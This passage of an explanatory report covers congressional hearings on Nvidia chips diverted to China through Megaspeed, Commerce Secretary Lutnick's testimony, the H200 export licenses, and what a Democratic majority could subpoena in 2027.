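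According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. His answer leaves open whether Nvidia made adequate checks, though a chief executive might not handle them himself.

Huang repeated the admission at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on December 3, saying that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He blamed leaks that occurred after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reported that he still did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

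Two exchanges were more relevant to the H200. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang supported selling some chips to China despite the security threat. He replied that older American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted it, which Britt called "totally unacceptable". Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang said that identifying the final users was "a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

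That second answer weakens the case for relying on license conditions, because some conditions depend on knowing who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia would face the same difficulty if a Chinese cloud company rented out its H200s, though Huang was not speaking specifically about the H200 licenses.

Warren combined the two issues in her opening statement. She said Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China", including to Chinese military companies, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She was probably referring to the license records, but those count approvals rather than sales and include AMD's chips.

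On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia had received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases as a witness rather than the focus of the cases. These statements leave open whether Nvidia's customers broke the law.

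### What do lawmakers want Lutnick to explain?

Lutnick first agreed to a public hearing on December 10, then withdrew and accepted a closed interview on December 17. Kight (2026) reported in *How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony* that Lutnick changed his mind again after Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, spoke to him several times and threatened a subpoena. The December 17 session became a public hearing before the full committee.

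Lawmakers want to know why Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, more than a year after it inspected the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said his department, State and Defense urged Commerce for months to act. Lutnick will also have to explain whether Nvidia influenced the investigation, according to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026).

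Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted BIS investigators in August 2025. He testified that he wanted to know what was happening after Singaporean authorities questioned Alice Huang, and whether Nvidia could provide information. According to The New York Times, Teter indicated that Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorized the contact. A Commerce official denied that Kessler had explicitly authorized it beforehand and said that he told the investigators to proceed "strictly by the book".

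Press reports say Commerce halted its investigation after Nvidia intervened. The joint statement says only that Justice took the lead sometime after the June inspection. Dated records of the transfer could show whether it came before or after Teter's call.

Whether Kessler let a company influence an investigation matters for the H200 because he also ran the licensing process and assured Congress in July that BIS had screened the buyers. Evidence that he did would make that assurance less convincing, but it would not show that BIS had approved any particular buyer improperly.

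Nvidia also says in its defense that Commerce never sent it an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. Such a letter formally notifies an exporter that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Scott has asked Commerce to preserve a list of all such letters since January 2025. If Commerce's records include none about Megaspeed, Nvidia's claim that it acted voluntarily would be stronger, and Commerce would have more to explain.

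House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chips. The firm held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock before Trump nominated him, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Financial firms often hold shares for clients or for trading, so that figure does not show how much Lutnick or his family stood to gain.

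A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about the department's work on diversion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*). The White House said Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

The hearing could also answer some of the questions Coons asked in the spring. Coons is not on the Banking Committee, but Warren, Kim or another member could ask how many more H200s Commerce plans to license and why Lutnick is confident that Alibaba's chips will not reach the army. Meeks has already asked why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications".

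### What changes when Democrats take control?

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. They will then be able to schedule hearings and approve subpoenas without Republican votes. Ranking members often become chairs when their party wins a majority, so Warren, Meeks, Wyden and Neal could each pursue, as chairs, the questions they raised in 2025 and 2026.

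The license records released in November stop at May 11, but BIS reportedly approved more firms later. Under ECRA, a Democratic majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee could vote to publish the later approvals, including the buyers' names and the quantities approved. That would show whether BIS changed its practice after Schumer and Coons objected.

Van Hollen is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, and has said he is prepared to withhold money from it. The chairmanship would give him more influence than he had in April, when he complained that Lutnick had not answered his letters.

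Control of Congress will not guarantee Democrats quick answers from the administration. Trump could claim executive privilege over his conversations with Huang, and the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute an official who defied a subpoena. A committee could ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take months or years. Democrats would also need Republican votes to override a veto of a ban on H200 sales, or to remove Lutnick if the House impeached him.

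Nvidia would have fewer grounds to refuse a subpoena, because a private company cannot claim executive privilege for its own business records. A committee could subpoena Nvidia's checks on Chinese buyers, its correspondence with BIS and its records of where licensed H200s went.
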